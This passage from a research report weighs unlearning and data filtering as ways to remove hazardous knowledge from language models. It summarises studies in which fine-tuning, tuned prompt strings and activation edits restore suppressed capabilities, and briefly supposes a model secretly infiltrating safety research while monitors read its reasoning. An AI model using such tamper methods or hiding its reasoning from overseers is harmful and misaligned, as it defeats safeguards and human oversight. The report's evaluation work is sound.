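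None of the experiments described so far tests the reply directly. Each WMDP question tests a single fact, so a score near chance shows that a model lacks many of the facts, but not which of them mattered. A researcher could test the reply with a harmless task that takes many steps, such as planning the repair of an unusual machine. She would remove one rare and necessary fact from the training data, leave the rest, and see whether the model could still complete the plan. Repeating this with different facts would show how often one missing fact is enough to make the plan fail, and how much other knowledge is lost along with it.

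## Whether a model can work out or look up what was removed

Removing one fact needed for a dangerous task stops a model from doing the task only if the model can't recover the fact. According to the third premise, a capable model usually can, by reasoning from what it still knows or by reading the fact in a document. But it can work out only what its remaining knowledge implies or makes likely, and look up only what somebody has written down, so how much it recovers depends on the kind of knowledge removed.

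### When the remaining facts imply the missing one

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, illustrate the problem with an invented family. Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross, and Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross. If a developer makes a model forget that Wyatt is Camila's child, the other two facts still point to it. (Wyatt could be her stepson. Many real inferences are like this, likely rather than certain, and a likely answer may be all that an attacker needs.)

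Let K be the facts the model knew before unlearning, U the facts that unlearning removed, and R the rules of inference, such as the one about husbands and fathers. The deductive closure Ω(K∖U, R) contains everything that follows from the remaining facts if one applies the rules as often as possible. Wu and colleagues count a fact k as deeply unlearned when

k ∉ Ω(K∖U, R)

Unlearning is superficial if the model has lost a fact but can still derive it from what it retains. The three ways to prevent this are to remove supporting facts, weaken the model's reasoning, or train it not to draw this one conclusion. The third leaves the supporting facts and the model's general reasoning alone.

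The developer can break a derivation by removing just one of the facts in it. But a fact may have many derivations, and the supporting facts can themselves be derived from others. If the model forgets that Xavier is Wyatt's father but remembers that Wyatt is Xavier's child, it can still work out the rest.

Wu and colleagues tested four common unlearning methods on models with up to eight billion weights. The test data described 100 fictitious people through 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, with 48 rules connecting the relationships. When the aim was to remove a single fact so that it could not be derived from the others, the methods either left enough behind to derive it or also removed more than 20 per cent of the irrelevant facts. For over half the facts, a search found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts whose removal would have prevented the derivation.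 A developer therefore has some choice about which supporting facts to give up, but the four methods do not select among these sets.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that chooses which related facts to remove so that the model can't work out the target fact from them. The program asks the model about things connected with the target fact's subject and follows the connections until it reaches the fact's object. Another language model checks that each chain supports the target fact. The program then picks the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every chain, where a fact's weight rises with the model's confidence in it.

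They tested this on relationships in the Harry Potter books, such as Ron and Ginny Weasley being siblings, which follows from their having the same parents. In each of two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, they targeted the 100 known facts with the most supporting chains. The table gives their results for gradient ascent, in per cent. A chain counts as fully broken if the model now gets any fact in it wrong, and as partly broken if the model only becomes less confident. The other columns show how often the model's answers about nearby facts stayed the same.

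| Facts unlearned | Qwen, chains broken | Qwen, nearby answers unchanged | Gemma, chains broken | Gemma, nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 79.9 | 88.5 | 55.2 | 88.8 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 96.3 | 70.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Targets and the cheapest sufficient set | 92.6 | 74.5 | 69.0 | 90.5 |

Targeting the supporting facts made Qwen lose another 14 points of nearby knowledge. A different method, which also trains on a retain set, had a better balance, breaking 88 per cent of the chains and leaving 89 per cent of nearby answers unchanged. General knowledge barely declined in either model. So removing A or B does damage, but mostly to nearby knowledge, at least for characters in a novel.

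The result is weaker than it looks because Wang, Niu and colleagues asked the models about the supporting facts but never had them try to derive the targets. They also did not retrain the models afterwards, a test on which gradient ascent does badly. The average score for broken chains in Qwen fell from 99 per cent with 50 targets to 73 per cent with 200, and a hazardous subject has far more than 200 facts. Relationships between characters are also unusually tidy, and nobody could list every way to infer a fact in chemistry.

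The Gemma model that lost all the supporting facts scored zero on a reasoning exam, down from 81 per cent, which gives an idea of how weakening a model's reasoning would affect the product.

The remaining option is a narrow exception, where the model reasons normally about every family except Camila's, but training tends to produce simple general patterns rather than isolated exceptions. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, provide some evidence that such exceptions are patchy. They had models unlearn facts such as a man's French citizenship, then asked questions that depend on the fact without mentioning it, such as which continent he was a citizen of. The questions used six forms of inference.

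How well the unlearning held up depended heavily on the form of the question. In a Llama model with eight billion weights, one method removed 64 per cent of the model's original accuracy on questions that chain two facts together, but only 28 per cent on questions that reason backwards from a false consequence. Another method removed 79 per cent on questions that rule out alternatives, but accuracy rose by 26 per cent on questions that apply a general rule to a particular case. Some correct answers may be guesses, since a French-sounding name is enough to suggest Europe. Still, a developer who tested only one form of question could easily have thought the fact was gone.

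### Inferring what no document states

A data filter can remove every document that states a fact and still leave hints about it scattered across thousands of others. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can combine such hints during training when no single document contains the answer.

In their best-known experiment, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on directions and noisy distances between known cities and places labelled only with numbers, such as "City 50337". The numbered places were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Each had about 5,000 training examples, all involving cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. The researchers then asked which city each number stood for, without including training examples in the prompt or letting the models reason in writing. On average, the models named the right city 56 per cent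 of the time. They could also use the city's identity to answer a further question, putting 57 per cent probability on the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

The other four tasks used more abstract patterns.

| Task | Training examples | What the model had to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions to known cities | Which city a number stands for | Correct city named 56% of the time |
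| Coins | Results of individual flips | How biased each coin is | Low accuracy, but the models' probabilities distinguished a bias of 0.7 from 0.8 in 30 of 32 cases |
| Functions | Single inputs and outputs | The definition of each of 19 functions | Correct for most of the simple functions, poor for the more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs from two unnamed functions | Which two functions were in use | Poor, but better than the baseline |
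| Parity | Whether sums of hidden ones and zeros are odd or even | The value of each hidden variable | 80% probability on the correct value, where guessing gives 50% |

The model seems to make the inference during training, not when it answers. GPT-3.5 essentially failed on the locations, coins and parity tasks when Treutlein and colleagues instead put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt, again without written reasoning. This is a problem for a developer who relies on filtering, because the model may acquire the missing fact without anyone seeing it written down.

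But the cities task is much easier than recovering a dangerous fact. The model already knew about Paris and only had to connect a new label to it. A model that has never learned a result in virology has nothing similar to connect the hints to. The hints in the cities task were also consistent, with nothing irrelevant mixed in. Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of the time were unlikely to connect hints in this way in cases that matter for safety, which would need much more complex inferences.

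Those models are now old, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, so current models may do better still. Follow-up work has extended the effect mainly to behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which models trained to choose risky options could sometimes describe themselves as risky, although no training example had described them that way. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models use facts from earlier training to make inferences about later examples. Both results make it more believable that models combine scattered information, but neither involves missing scientific knowledge.

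### Facts that reappear while a model reasons

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and facts that a developer tried to remove sometimes appear there. Often the model still has the fact stored, even though it seems to be working it out.

Yoon, Jeung and No (2025), in *R-TOFU*, fine-tuned a reasoning model with eight billion weights on 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors, each with a written chain of reasoning and an answer. They then had it unlearn some of the authors and scored how much it had forgotten from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). When they trained the model to replace only its final answers with "I don't know", the answers scored 0.92 but the reasoning scored 0.08. Gradient ascent on the reasoning alone gave more even scores of 0.57 and 0.46.

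Other versions of the model failed in the opposite way. After four passes of unlearning, one seemed to have lost all the targeted content when it reasoned normally, but much of it came back when Yoon and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning.

An invented author's biography cannot be inferred from other facts, so the model must have kept it in its weights. This is another case of suppression, and suppressed facts can also come out in a model's reasoning. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) found much the same with hazardous material. After RMU, a reasoning model with 14 billion weights changed its final answers to WMDP questions but still wrote sensitive content in its reasoning.

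Reasoning can also help a model recall facts that it otherwise can't produce. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked three models mostly simple factual questions, with reasoning switched on and off. They drew up to 100 answers per question and measured the share of questions with at least one correct answer. Reasoning raised that share for all three models and nearly doubled it in some cases. Much of the gain came from the models listing related facts first, which seems to make the right answer easier to retrieve.

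If an unlearned model produces the missing fact after thinking for a long time, it may have remembered the fact rather than worked it out. To find out which, a researcher would need to give the same questions and the same thinking time to a model that never learned the subject. That model might struggle, because Gekhman and colleagues found that false statements in the reasoning make a false final answer more likely, and a model with large gaps in a subject will probably make more such statements.

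### What reasoning alone can restore

Knowledge that follows logically from other knowledge is the easiest to restore. A theorem follows from its axioms, and the flaw in a program follows from the program's code and the rules of the language. A model that has the premises and reasons well enough can work out a deleted conclusion, so the deletion only slows it down. Much of the knowledge needed to attack software can be worked out this way.

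Experimental results are different because they could have turned out otherwise. A chemist who wants to know which of a thousand dyes fades least in sunlight can rule out many of them from their structure, but she has to test the rest in the sun. WMDP contains questions of this type, including one about which mutations researchers observed in a particular experiment on virus transmission. A model can't work out the answer from general biology, however long it reasons.

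A model may still make good guesses about what was removed. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered protein model on measurements of non-viral proteins, its predictions for viral proteins improved a good deal, because the two kinds of protein have a lot in common. A good guess is more useful when it is easy to check. In software, a model with access to a computer can test a suspected flaw within seconds by running a program, so it can replace missing results with its own experiments. In virology, a check may take a laboratory and several weeks, and someone has to do the work by hand.

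That work requires practical skill, such as noticing that a cell culture looks slightly wrong before it fails. People learn this skill mostly by doing the work, and they write down only part of what they learn. Filtering can remove the written part, though a model might reconstruct some of it from general principles. The unwritten part was never in the training data, so filtering and reasoning make little difference to it.

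On this account, the premise that a model can work out what was removed is strong for software and fairly weak for specialised virology. Entanglement was also less of an obstacle to removal in virology, partly for the same reason. A fact that few other facts depend on tends to be one that few other facts imply, so it is easier to remove and harder to work out again.

This argument rests on the nature of the knowledge. The experiments above do not test it directly, because none of them gives a filtered model a long time to reason about the hazardous questions it fails. The low scores of the *Deep Ignorance* models are not much help here, because O'Brien and colleagues did not train those models as assistants, let alone as reasoning models.

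Language models trained only on old text would allow a harmless version of the test. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several such models, which have up to 13 billion weights and cutoff dates between 1875 and 1930. A researcher could ask one of them to prove a theorem from after its cutoff date and to give the result of a physical measurement from the same period. If the distinction between derivable and contingent knowledge is right, the model should do better on the theorem. But it might fail at both, since these models are small and may reason poorly.

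### Whether anyone would see the reasoning

Bruce Lee doubts that cheap robust unlearning is possible, but he still thinks robust removal is worth having even if a model can work out what is missing. His example is a model that is secretly trying to infiltrate AI safety research. If information about where researchers discuss their work and what their tests look like has been removed, the model has to work it out, and a developer who reads its reasoning has a better chance of catching it. Lee adds that this holds only if models continue to reason in natural language.

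He also assumes that someone other than the user is reading the model's reasoning. That is realistic for a closed model, but a person who runs an open-weight model on his own computer can read its reasoning himself and has no reason to report it. He further assumes that the model works out the answer when it is asked. In the cities experiment, the models worked out the answer during training and could then give it without any written reasoning.

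A model's visible reasoning may also not show how it reached its answer. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the repeated sentence "Let me think." Accuracy on one set of factual questions was 20.6 per cent without reasoning and 26.2 per cent with this filler, so the model was apparently doing useful computation that the text did not show.

However, performance on the same questions stopped improving at about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined, and filler never helped as much as real reasoning. The test also involved recalling facts, which takes fewer steps than deriving them. A long derivation probably still needs written steps, so Lee's reply is fairly convincing for a closed model that has to work out something complicated.

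### Reading what the model no longer knows

Researchers have tested lookup more directly than re-derivation. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the WMDP document collection and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. They asked for questions that experts could answer from memory and that non-experts would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model answered the questions twice, once from memory ("closed-book") and once with the abstract in the prompt ("open-book").

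The filtered models did well when given the abstract, as did the unfiltered one, because filtering doesn't remove a model's ability to use text in its prompt. Some safeguards can make a model worse at using hazardous text in its prompt, but none that O'Brien and colleagues tested still worked when fine-tuning was combined with open-book questions.

They suggest that this is less worrying when the information is easy to find, because the model then adds little to what a person could learn by searching and reading. This is true almost by design in their own test, where the question is trivial for anyone who has the abstract, and a model that answers it saves them about a minute of reading.

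The reply is less convincing when the material is harder to understand. Someone restoring an old motorcycle might have the manual for a slightly different model, a parts catalogue and a dozen contradictory forum posts. He could read every page and still not know which instructions apply to his engine, or why it stalls after he has followed them. A good assistant could compare the sources, explain unfamiliar terms and suggest what to check next, which he could not easily get from the pages himself. A novice with a stack of virology papers is in a similar position, while a trained virologist gains much less from the help.

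It is not clear how well a filtered model could learn the removed material from specialised papers. Its general reasoning is intact, but these papers assume background knowledge that the filter may also have removed. The model could look that up too, though each extra step is another chance to misunderstand something. The open-book test didn't measure this ability, because every question came with a single short passage that contained the answer.

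The test also left out the search for documents. Someone has to know what to look for and recognise the right document, and a model that has never come across the technical terms may be bad at both. Much of what a filter removes is presumably still on the open web, so a model that was good at searching could undo nearly all of what filtering achieves. A filtered model's ignorance protects against a user with a search engine mainly to the extent that the user can't find or understand the material without expert help.

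## How to test and score removal that is a matter of degree

None of the removals described so far is absolute, so a developer who wants to rely on one has to measure how much protection it gives. A weak test may miss a capability that the model still has, but a strong one may teach the model the capability it was meant to detect.

### Why a failed attempt proves little

If a tester tries a thousand prompts on an unlearned model and gets no hazardous answer, she knows only that those thousand prompts don't work. Nobody can try every prompt, because there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, as Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. The worst behaviour she finds is therefore only a lower bound on the worst the model could produce.

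A tester can attack a model harder than its users could. The idea comes from safety engineering, where engineers design a building to carry several times the load they expect. If the model is closed and its users can only type prompts, the tester can retrain its weights or alter its activations, which Che and colleagues call model tampering.

"Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities" tested five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks on each of 65 models. Sixty-four were unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, made with eight unlearning methods and saved at eight checkpoints per method. The other was a published model protected by TAR, a tamper-resistance method. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute also ran its own prompt attack, which it kept secret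 from most of the research team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

A model that resists fine-tuning will therefore probably resist prompts too, but there are exceptions, so this isn't guaranteed. All 65 models also come from one base model, and other models may behave differently. The table gives the best checkpoint's percentage accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for three of the methods.

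| Method | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

A tester who used only prompts would have concluded that circuit breaking had removed nearly all the knowledge. The fine-tuning attacks each used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. A single step raised the score by over 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR resisted the attacks best, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model often struggled to write fluent text.

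TAR also shows how easily a developer can overestimate a defence. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR and presented it as the first method to withstand the paper's rigorous attacks, some of which lasted thousands of steps. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of those attacks with the original code and settings, running each five times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples. In the original tests, two of the three attacks had failed completely and the third had reached about 45 per cent on WMDP biology. In the repeats, the best of each attack's five runs passed 60 per cent. The original figures fell within the range of the repeats, so TAR's developers had reported real results that happened to favour the defence.

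An attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result. If each run has a one-in-five chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 67 per cent over five runs (1 − 0.8⁵) and about 99 per cent over twenty. Qi and colleagues therefore want developers to emphasise the worst case. TAR's headline result was an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings. Only two of the 28 used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power and had largely broken the defence.

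Attacks that look different can overlap a good deal. When Che and colleagues analysed how well their 11 attacks worked across the 65 models, three underlying factors accounted for 89 per cent of the variation. A long list of failed attacks is therefore weaker evidence of removal than its length suggests.

Understanding how the defence works is a better guide to which attacks to try. Qi and colleagues noticed that the TAR model's loss jumped in the first few steps of some attacks, apparently because huge gradients were wrecking the model before it could learn anything. When they made the start of training more stable, fine-tuning reliably recovered most of the lost accuracy.

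### When the test teaches the model

Stronger attacks usually involve more training, which gives the model new information. The score may then rise only because the tester has taught the model something. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*.

Feng and colleagues demonstrated this with Phi-1.5, a small language model that had nothing to recover because it came out before TOFU, the benchmark of facts about invented authors. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about 200 of these authors, fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, and tested it on others. Accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly, even though facts about one invented author imply nothing about another. Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to accidental patterns in the benchmark that help a model pick the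 right option. A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model might have reported that the unlearning had failed.

Prompts can carry new information too. Łucki and colleagues had earlier found a string of 100 tokens which, placed before each question, raised an unlearned model to nearly 55 per cent on WMDP biology. Feng and colleagues compared the information such a string could hold with the information in the answers:

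capacity of the string ≈ 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

information in the answers ≈ 1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, and the test has just under 1,300 questions with four options each. The string is therefore long enough, in principle, to contain all the answers the model got right.

The string probably didn't contain the answers, because Łucki and colleagues tuned it on fewer than ten questions, which could hardly have supplied the answers to the rest. It more likely brought back some suppressed knowledge or led the model to answer in a way that raises scores on multiple-choice tests. Feng and colleagues tried to settle the matter by overtraining a small Llama model on the test questions, tuning a string on that model, and giving the string to the ordinary version. The ordinary version's score rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. But that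 version had never undergone unlearning, so the string may just have helped it use biology knowledge it already had.

The objection is not a good defence of the standard unlearning methods. In another test by Łucki and colleagues, training on five examples from the retain set raised the score of a model unlearned with RMU from 29.9 to 62.4 per cent. The original model had scored 64.4. The gain is about 400 questions, and five examples can't contain that many answers. They might have taught the model a shortcut, such as always choosing the longest option, but that scores only 46 per cent. Most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

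Feng and colleagues recommend that testers state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may add. They admit that their ways of measuring this information are rough. Counting a prompt's bits gives only the maximum information it could hold, and the information added by fine-tuning is even harder to measure.

### What a multiple-choice score measures

The result of a test can depend on how the tester reads the answer. When Feng and colleagues attacked a model with a tuned string of this kind, it scored 53.9 per cent on WMDP biology if they took the letter it thought most probable, but 26.3 per cent if it had to write out its answer. Similarly, after fine-tuning, unlearned models mostly regained their scores when judged by letters, but some recovered much less when judged by the probability of the answer's text.

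The question format can also hide knowledge. An early version of the TAR model scored about 25 per cent on WMDP biology in the usual format. It scored over 45 per cent when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the chat format the model was built for and had people or GPT-4o read its written replies. A tester therefore needs to try several formats and report all the results.

Automatic scoring of written answers can overstate forgetting. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a model made to unlearn which language an invented author writes in. A standard measure of overlap with the original answer fell from 1.00 to 0.20, but the model's reply still contained the correct answer, "English".

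A more basic weakness of WMDP is that models can guess some answers from patterns in the questions. When O'Brien and colleagues discarded the easily guessed biology questions, 868 were left, about two-thirds of the set. They also found that training on false biology often raised their models' scores, and they suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit these patterns.

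Something similar may have happened when researchers attacked their own filtered models by altering the models' activations. The attack worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions but not on the version that never shows the options together. The researchers suggest that the models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests. If a score rises only when the options are shown together, the tester has little evidence that any knowledge came back.

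Even a test that nobody could pass by guessing would measure only factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that real assistance with a biological weapon may also require a model to interpret images and use software tools. A model could also score no better than chance but still give useful advice about a failed experiment after reading the user's notes.

This also affects relearning tests. A curve of WMDP scores shows how fast certain facts return, but practical ability might return sooner, later or not at all. To find out, a researcher could remove a harmless practical subject, such as bicycle repair, from a model, retrain it, and record when its advice starts to help people repair real bicycles.

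### Comparing with a model that never learned the subject

The never-trained baseline offers a direct answer to the objection about teaching. The tester runs the same attack on the unlearned model and on the baseline. Whatever the baseline gains comes from new knowledge or better test-taking, so only the unlearned model's extra gain counts as recovery. Suppose the unlearned model rises from 25 to 60 per cent and the baseline from 25 to 40. Then the attack itself taught the models about 15 points' worth, and the other 20 points are recovery. (This assumes that the two effects simply add up, which is only roughly true.)

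One can also compare how much training each model needs. Let T(M) be the amount of text on the removed subject that model M needs to reach a chosen level of performance, and let O be the baseline. Then

relearning ratio = T(M) / T(O)

A ratio near 0 means the capability was only suppressed, and a ratio of 1 meets the standard for robust removal. The ratio can exceed 1, as it did when Glarou and Jaggi added active suppression to filtering.

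The numbers in this worked example come from Shilov and colleagues. They removed biology from their Wikipedia models in several ways, then fine-tuned all the weights of each model on equal parts of biology and other text until it predicted biology articles as well as the unfiltered model did. The strictly filtered model is the closest one here to a never-trained baseline, so the last column divides each model's total by that model's total.

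| Removal method | Training steps | Biology tokens (millions) | Relearning ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 | 0.14 |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 | 0.92 |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 | 1 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 | 1 |

After RMU, the model needed only about a seventh as much text to relearn biology as a model that started with almost no knowledge of it, so most of the apparent removal was suppression. Gradient masking matched the strict filter. The weak filter came within 25 steps, a difference too small to mean much.

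The strict filter is an imperfect baseline for ignorance of biology, because it removed neighbouring subjects that would have made biology easier to relearn and must have missed some biology in articles on other topics. With the weak filter as the baseline, the ratio is 0.15 for RMU and 1.08 for masking, which doesn't change the verdict on either method.

A single ratio also doesn't show how recovery changes over the course of fine-tuning. The masked model had recovered less of the knowledge than the strictly filtered one for the first 150 steps, but then lost this advantage. The early steps matter most against an attacker who needs only part of the knowledge, because he can stop early. *TamperTest*, a framework for testing open-weight models, therefore tracks a model throughout fine-tuning and combines the results into one number, the tamper resistance integral.

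A model may also relearn slowly because it is worse at everything. Masking had slightly raised the loss on general text, so Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with a weakly filtered one whose training they had stopped early, when it had the same general loss. The two models behaved alike in the later stages of retraining. Masking's small lead over the weak filter may therefore exist because the masked model is slightly weaker overall. RMU's ratio is far too low for this to change the conclusion.

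Developers can rarely compare a large model with one retrained from scratch. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls this comparison the gold standard but judges it infeasible for modern language models. Researchers rely on indirect measures instead, and without a common standard they can't easily compare results across studies. The models that O'Brien and colleagues released partly solve this problem because they include filtered and unfiltered versions with the same design. Researchers could apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered version, then attack both versions, using the filtered one as the baseline.

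### What a full score has to state

A relearning ratio of 1 can still mean very little safety, because it shows only that the model is as hard to teach as one that never had the capability. The filtered protein models had about as little knowledge of viral proteins as a model can have, yet teaching them cost less than 80 dollars. Evaluators therefore also need to know how much effort it takes to teach a model that never had the capability.

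A full score therefore has to include the absolute amounts of computing, data and expertise needed to restore the capability. Each needs a separate figure, because an attacker may have plenty of one and little of another. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the computing for the attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models costs about 200 dollars, four times Maiwald and colleagues' estimate but still trivial. The post also points out that nobody can say how the number of steps needed will change as models grow. The protein study has since measured this for one kind of biological model.

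In Shilov and colleagues' test, recovery after masking took about 184 million tokens in total. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, that is roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, which a modern graphics processor can do in well under an hour. So the masked model has a perfect ratio, but its protection lasts for less than an hour of computing. (The model is tiny, and a larger one would cost more to retrain.)

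The score must also include the **useful capability lost**. Che and colleagues combine forgetting and damage in one formula:

unlearning score = (fall in WMDP accuracy − fall in general ability) / (original WMDP accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

A score of 1 means that the model does no better than guessing on WMDP and has lost no general ability. RMU lowered WMDP accuracy by 0.44 and general ability, averaged over three tests, by 0.06, a difference of 0.38. A drop from the original WMDP accuracy of 0.70 to the guessing level of 0.25 would be 0.45, so RMU scores 0.38/0.45, or 0.84. TAR scores only 0.09 because it reduced general ability so much.

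Circuit breaking scores highest, at 0.96, although fine-tuning restored almost everything it had removed. The formula uses accuracy before any attack, so a method that only suppresses a capability can score as well as one that removes it. If we use accuracy after the best tampering attack instead, circuit breaking falls to 0.07, TAR to −0.09 and RMU to 0.16, the highest of the eight scores. These scores are a much better measure of what the methods achieved.

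Combining forgetting and damage into one score still has drawbacks. General tests may miss damage in subjects close to the removed one, where damage is most likely. Qi and colleagues found that the second version of TAR had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions. Developers should report forgetting and damage separately, and measure damage in neighbouring subjects as well as general ones.

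Finally, a score has to specify the **attacker**. Qi and colleagues compare this with the rating of safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover explosives or longer attacks, but buyers know what level of protection to expect. An equivalent rating for a model would specify the attacker's skill, computing budget, data and permitted methods.

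Those methods have to go beyond fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that testing an open-weight model's resistance to harmful retraining is not enough, because someone who runs the model himself can manipulate its prompts or internal activations with far fewer resources. Testers should also try supplying documents, because Shilov and colleagues expect their masked models, like filtered ones, to use hazardous information that an attacker puts in the prompt. The relearning ratio is therefore nearly irrelevant when an attacker already has the right papers.

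### What would refute a claim of removal

A claim of robust removal implies a relearning ratio of at least 1 under every attack, so one attack with a clearly lower ratio refutes it. The tester has to give the baseline the same number of attempts, because the best of twenty runs on one model will usually beat a single run on the other.

Qi and colleagues propose a test that takes fewer resources and can work without a baseline. If a model has lost information, training it on text that doesn't contain that information should not bring it back. The TAR model failed this test, since fine-tuning on the retain set restored much of its WMDP accuracy. Training on 100 harmless examples also largely undid RepNoise, another defence, which trains a model to withhold answers to harmful requests.

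Neither failure is quite conclusive. TAR's retain set contains general biology, which might itself help with some WMDP questions. RepNoise is supposed to remove harmful information, but the test measured how often the model complied with harmful requests, and harmless training can make a model more willing to answer without restoring any facts. Ideally, a tester would train the unlearned model on text from a distant subject and give the same training to a model that never had the capability. If the unlearned model improves and the other does not, the capability was not removed.

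Verbatim recall can also refute a claim that knowledge was removed. Feng and colleagues suggest finding the shortest prompt that makes the model reproduce a passage from the forget set word for word, then dividing the passage's length by the prompt's. If an 8-token prompt produces a 40-token passage, the ratio is 5, and most of the passage must have come from the weights. A low ratio doesn't show that the knowledge was removed, because a model can know a fact without remembering any text that states it.

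A claim that restoring a capability would take more than a stated budget is refuted when anyone restores it within that budget, whatever the relearning ratio. If a developer states no budget and only calls the removal "durable" or "tamper-resistant", they can dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic. Qi and colleagues chose to study TAR and RepNoise because the papers that introduced them described the attackers each method was meant to resist and what would count as failure.

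## How much credit to give access control, monitoring and defence in depth

Misuse depends on how a model is deployed as well as on the resources needed to restore a removed capability. Someone who wants harmful help from a closed model has to open an account, get his questions past the provider's filters, and learn something useful before the provider bans him. If removal only makes a capability harder to restore, it is one more obstacle, and it makes sense to assess the deployment as a whole, including the model, who may use it and on what terms, and the provider's ability to notice misuse.

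*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls the search for one extremely dependable technique the "unitary model" of AI safety. Demanding that the removal of a capability withstand every attempt to elicit it fits this model. The paper argues for defence in depth, which uses several protections so that some can fail without disaster, because no single technique guarantees enough safety. Nuclear plants, for example, need reliable reactors, but also surveillance and emergency plans in case a reactor fails.

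On this approach, removal earns credit for what it adds to the other protections. Let R₀ be the chance that a given adversary gets useful help from the deployment without the removal, and R₁ the chance with it. Then

credit for removal = R₀ − R₁

Suppose a filter cuts a novice's chance of getting useful help from an unguarded model from 80 per cent to 40 (the figures are invented). If the developer publishes the weights, the filter gets credit for the full 40 percentage points. If the model stays behind access control and monitoring that stop 96 per cent of attempts, the filter lowers the chance from 3.2 per cent to 1.6, so it gets credit for 1.6 points, one twenty-fifth as much. The real difference may be larger, because people who get past a provider's safeguards are probably also better than average at getting round a filter. But the best closed models are more capable than the best open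 ones, so each point of reduction may prevent more harm in a closed model.

### Arguing from inability and arguing from safeguards

*FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, describes how AI companies handle severe risks from weapons information, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. According to the report, some developers and outside researchers have begun to document their safeguards in a way similar to safety cases, which engineers in other industries write to argue that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Some also try to estimate the remaining risk, taking into account each safeguard, how well the safeguards work together and how secure the surrounding infrastructure is.

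A safety case for a dangerous capability can rest on inability or on safeguards. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't give an adversary meaningful help, however hard the adversary tries to elicit it, so no other barrier is needed. In a safeguards case, the developer accepts that the model could help but argues that the adversary is unlikely to get that help from this deployment.

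An inability case is attractive because it still holds if monitoring fails, a customer lies about his identity, or a thief copies the weights. But the developer has to test the model against everything an adversary could do, which for an open-weight model includes retraining it and giving it documents. The filtered models described earlier can use hazardous text in their prompts, so even a complete lack of hazardous knowledge doesn't establish inability in this sense.

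A safeguard case needs many more premises than an inability case, about who the users are, how much the monitoring catches, how fast the company reacts and how well it protects the weights. It also goes out of date as attackers learn, but it can count partial protections. Chen and colleagues reduced harmful capabilities by filtering Anthropic's training data. That reduction is far too small for an inability case, but a safeguard case could include it if the company also showed how much it matters to an adversary.

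Companies have turned to arguments based on safeguards when they could no longer show that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues recount that Anthropic activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with a basic scientific background to obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, also as a precaution.

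A developer can also use both arguments for the same model, by arguing that a filtered model can't meaningfully help a novice and relying on monitoring and weight security to deal with experts. This seems the most promising use of removal in a safety case, since the evidence on retraining and lookup suggests that a filter's protection depends heavily on what the adversary already knows.

### What each practice contributes

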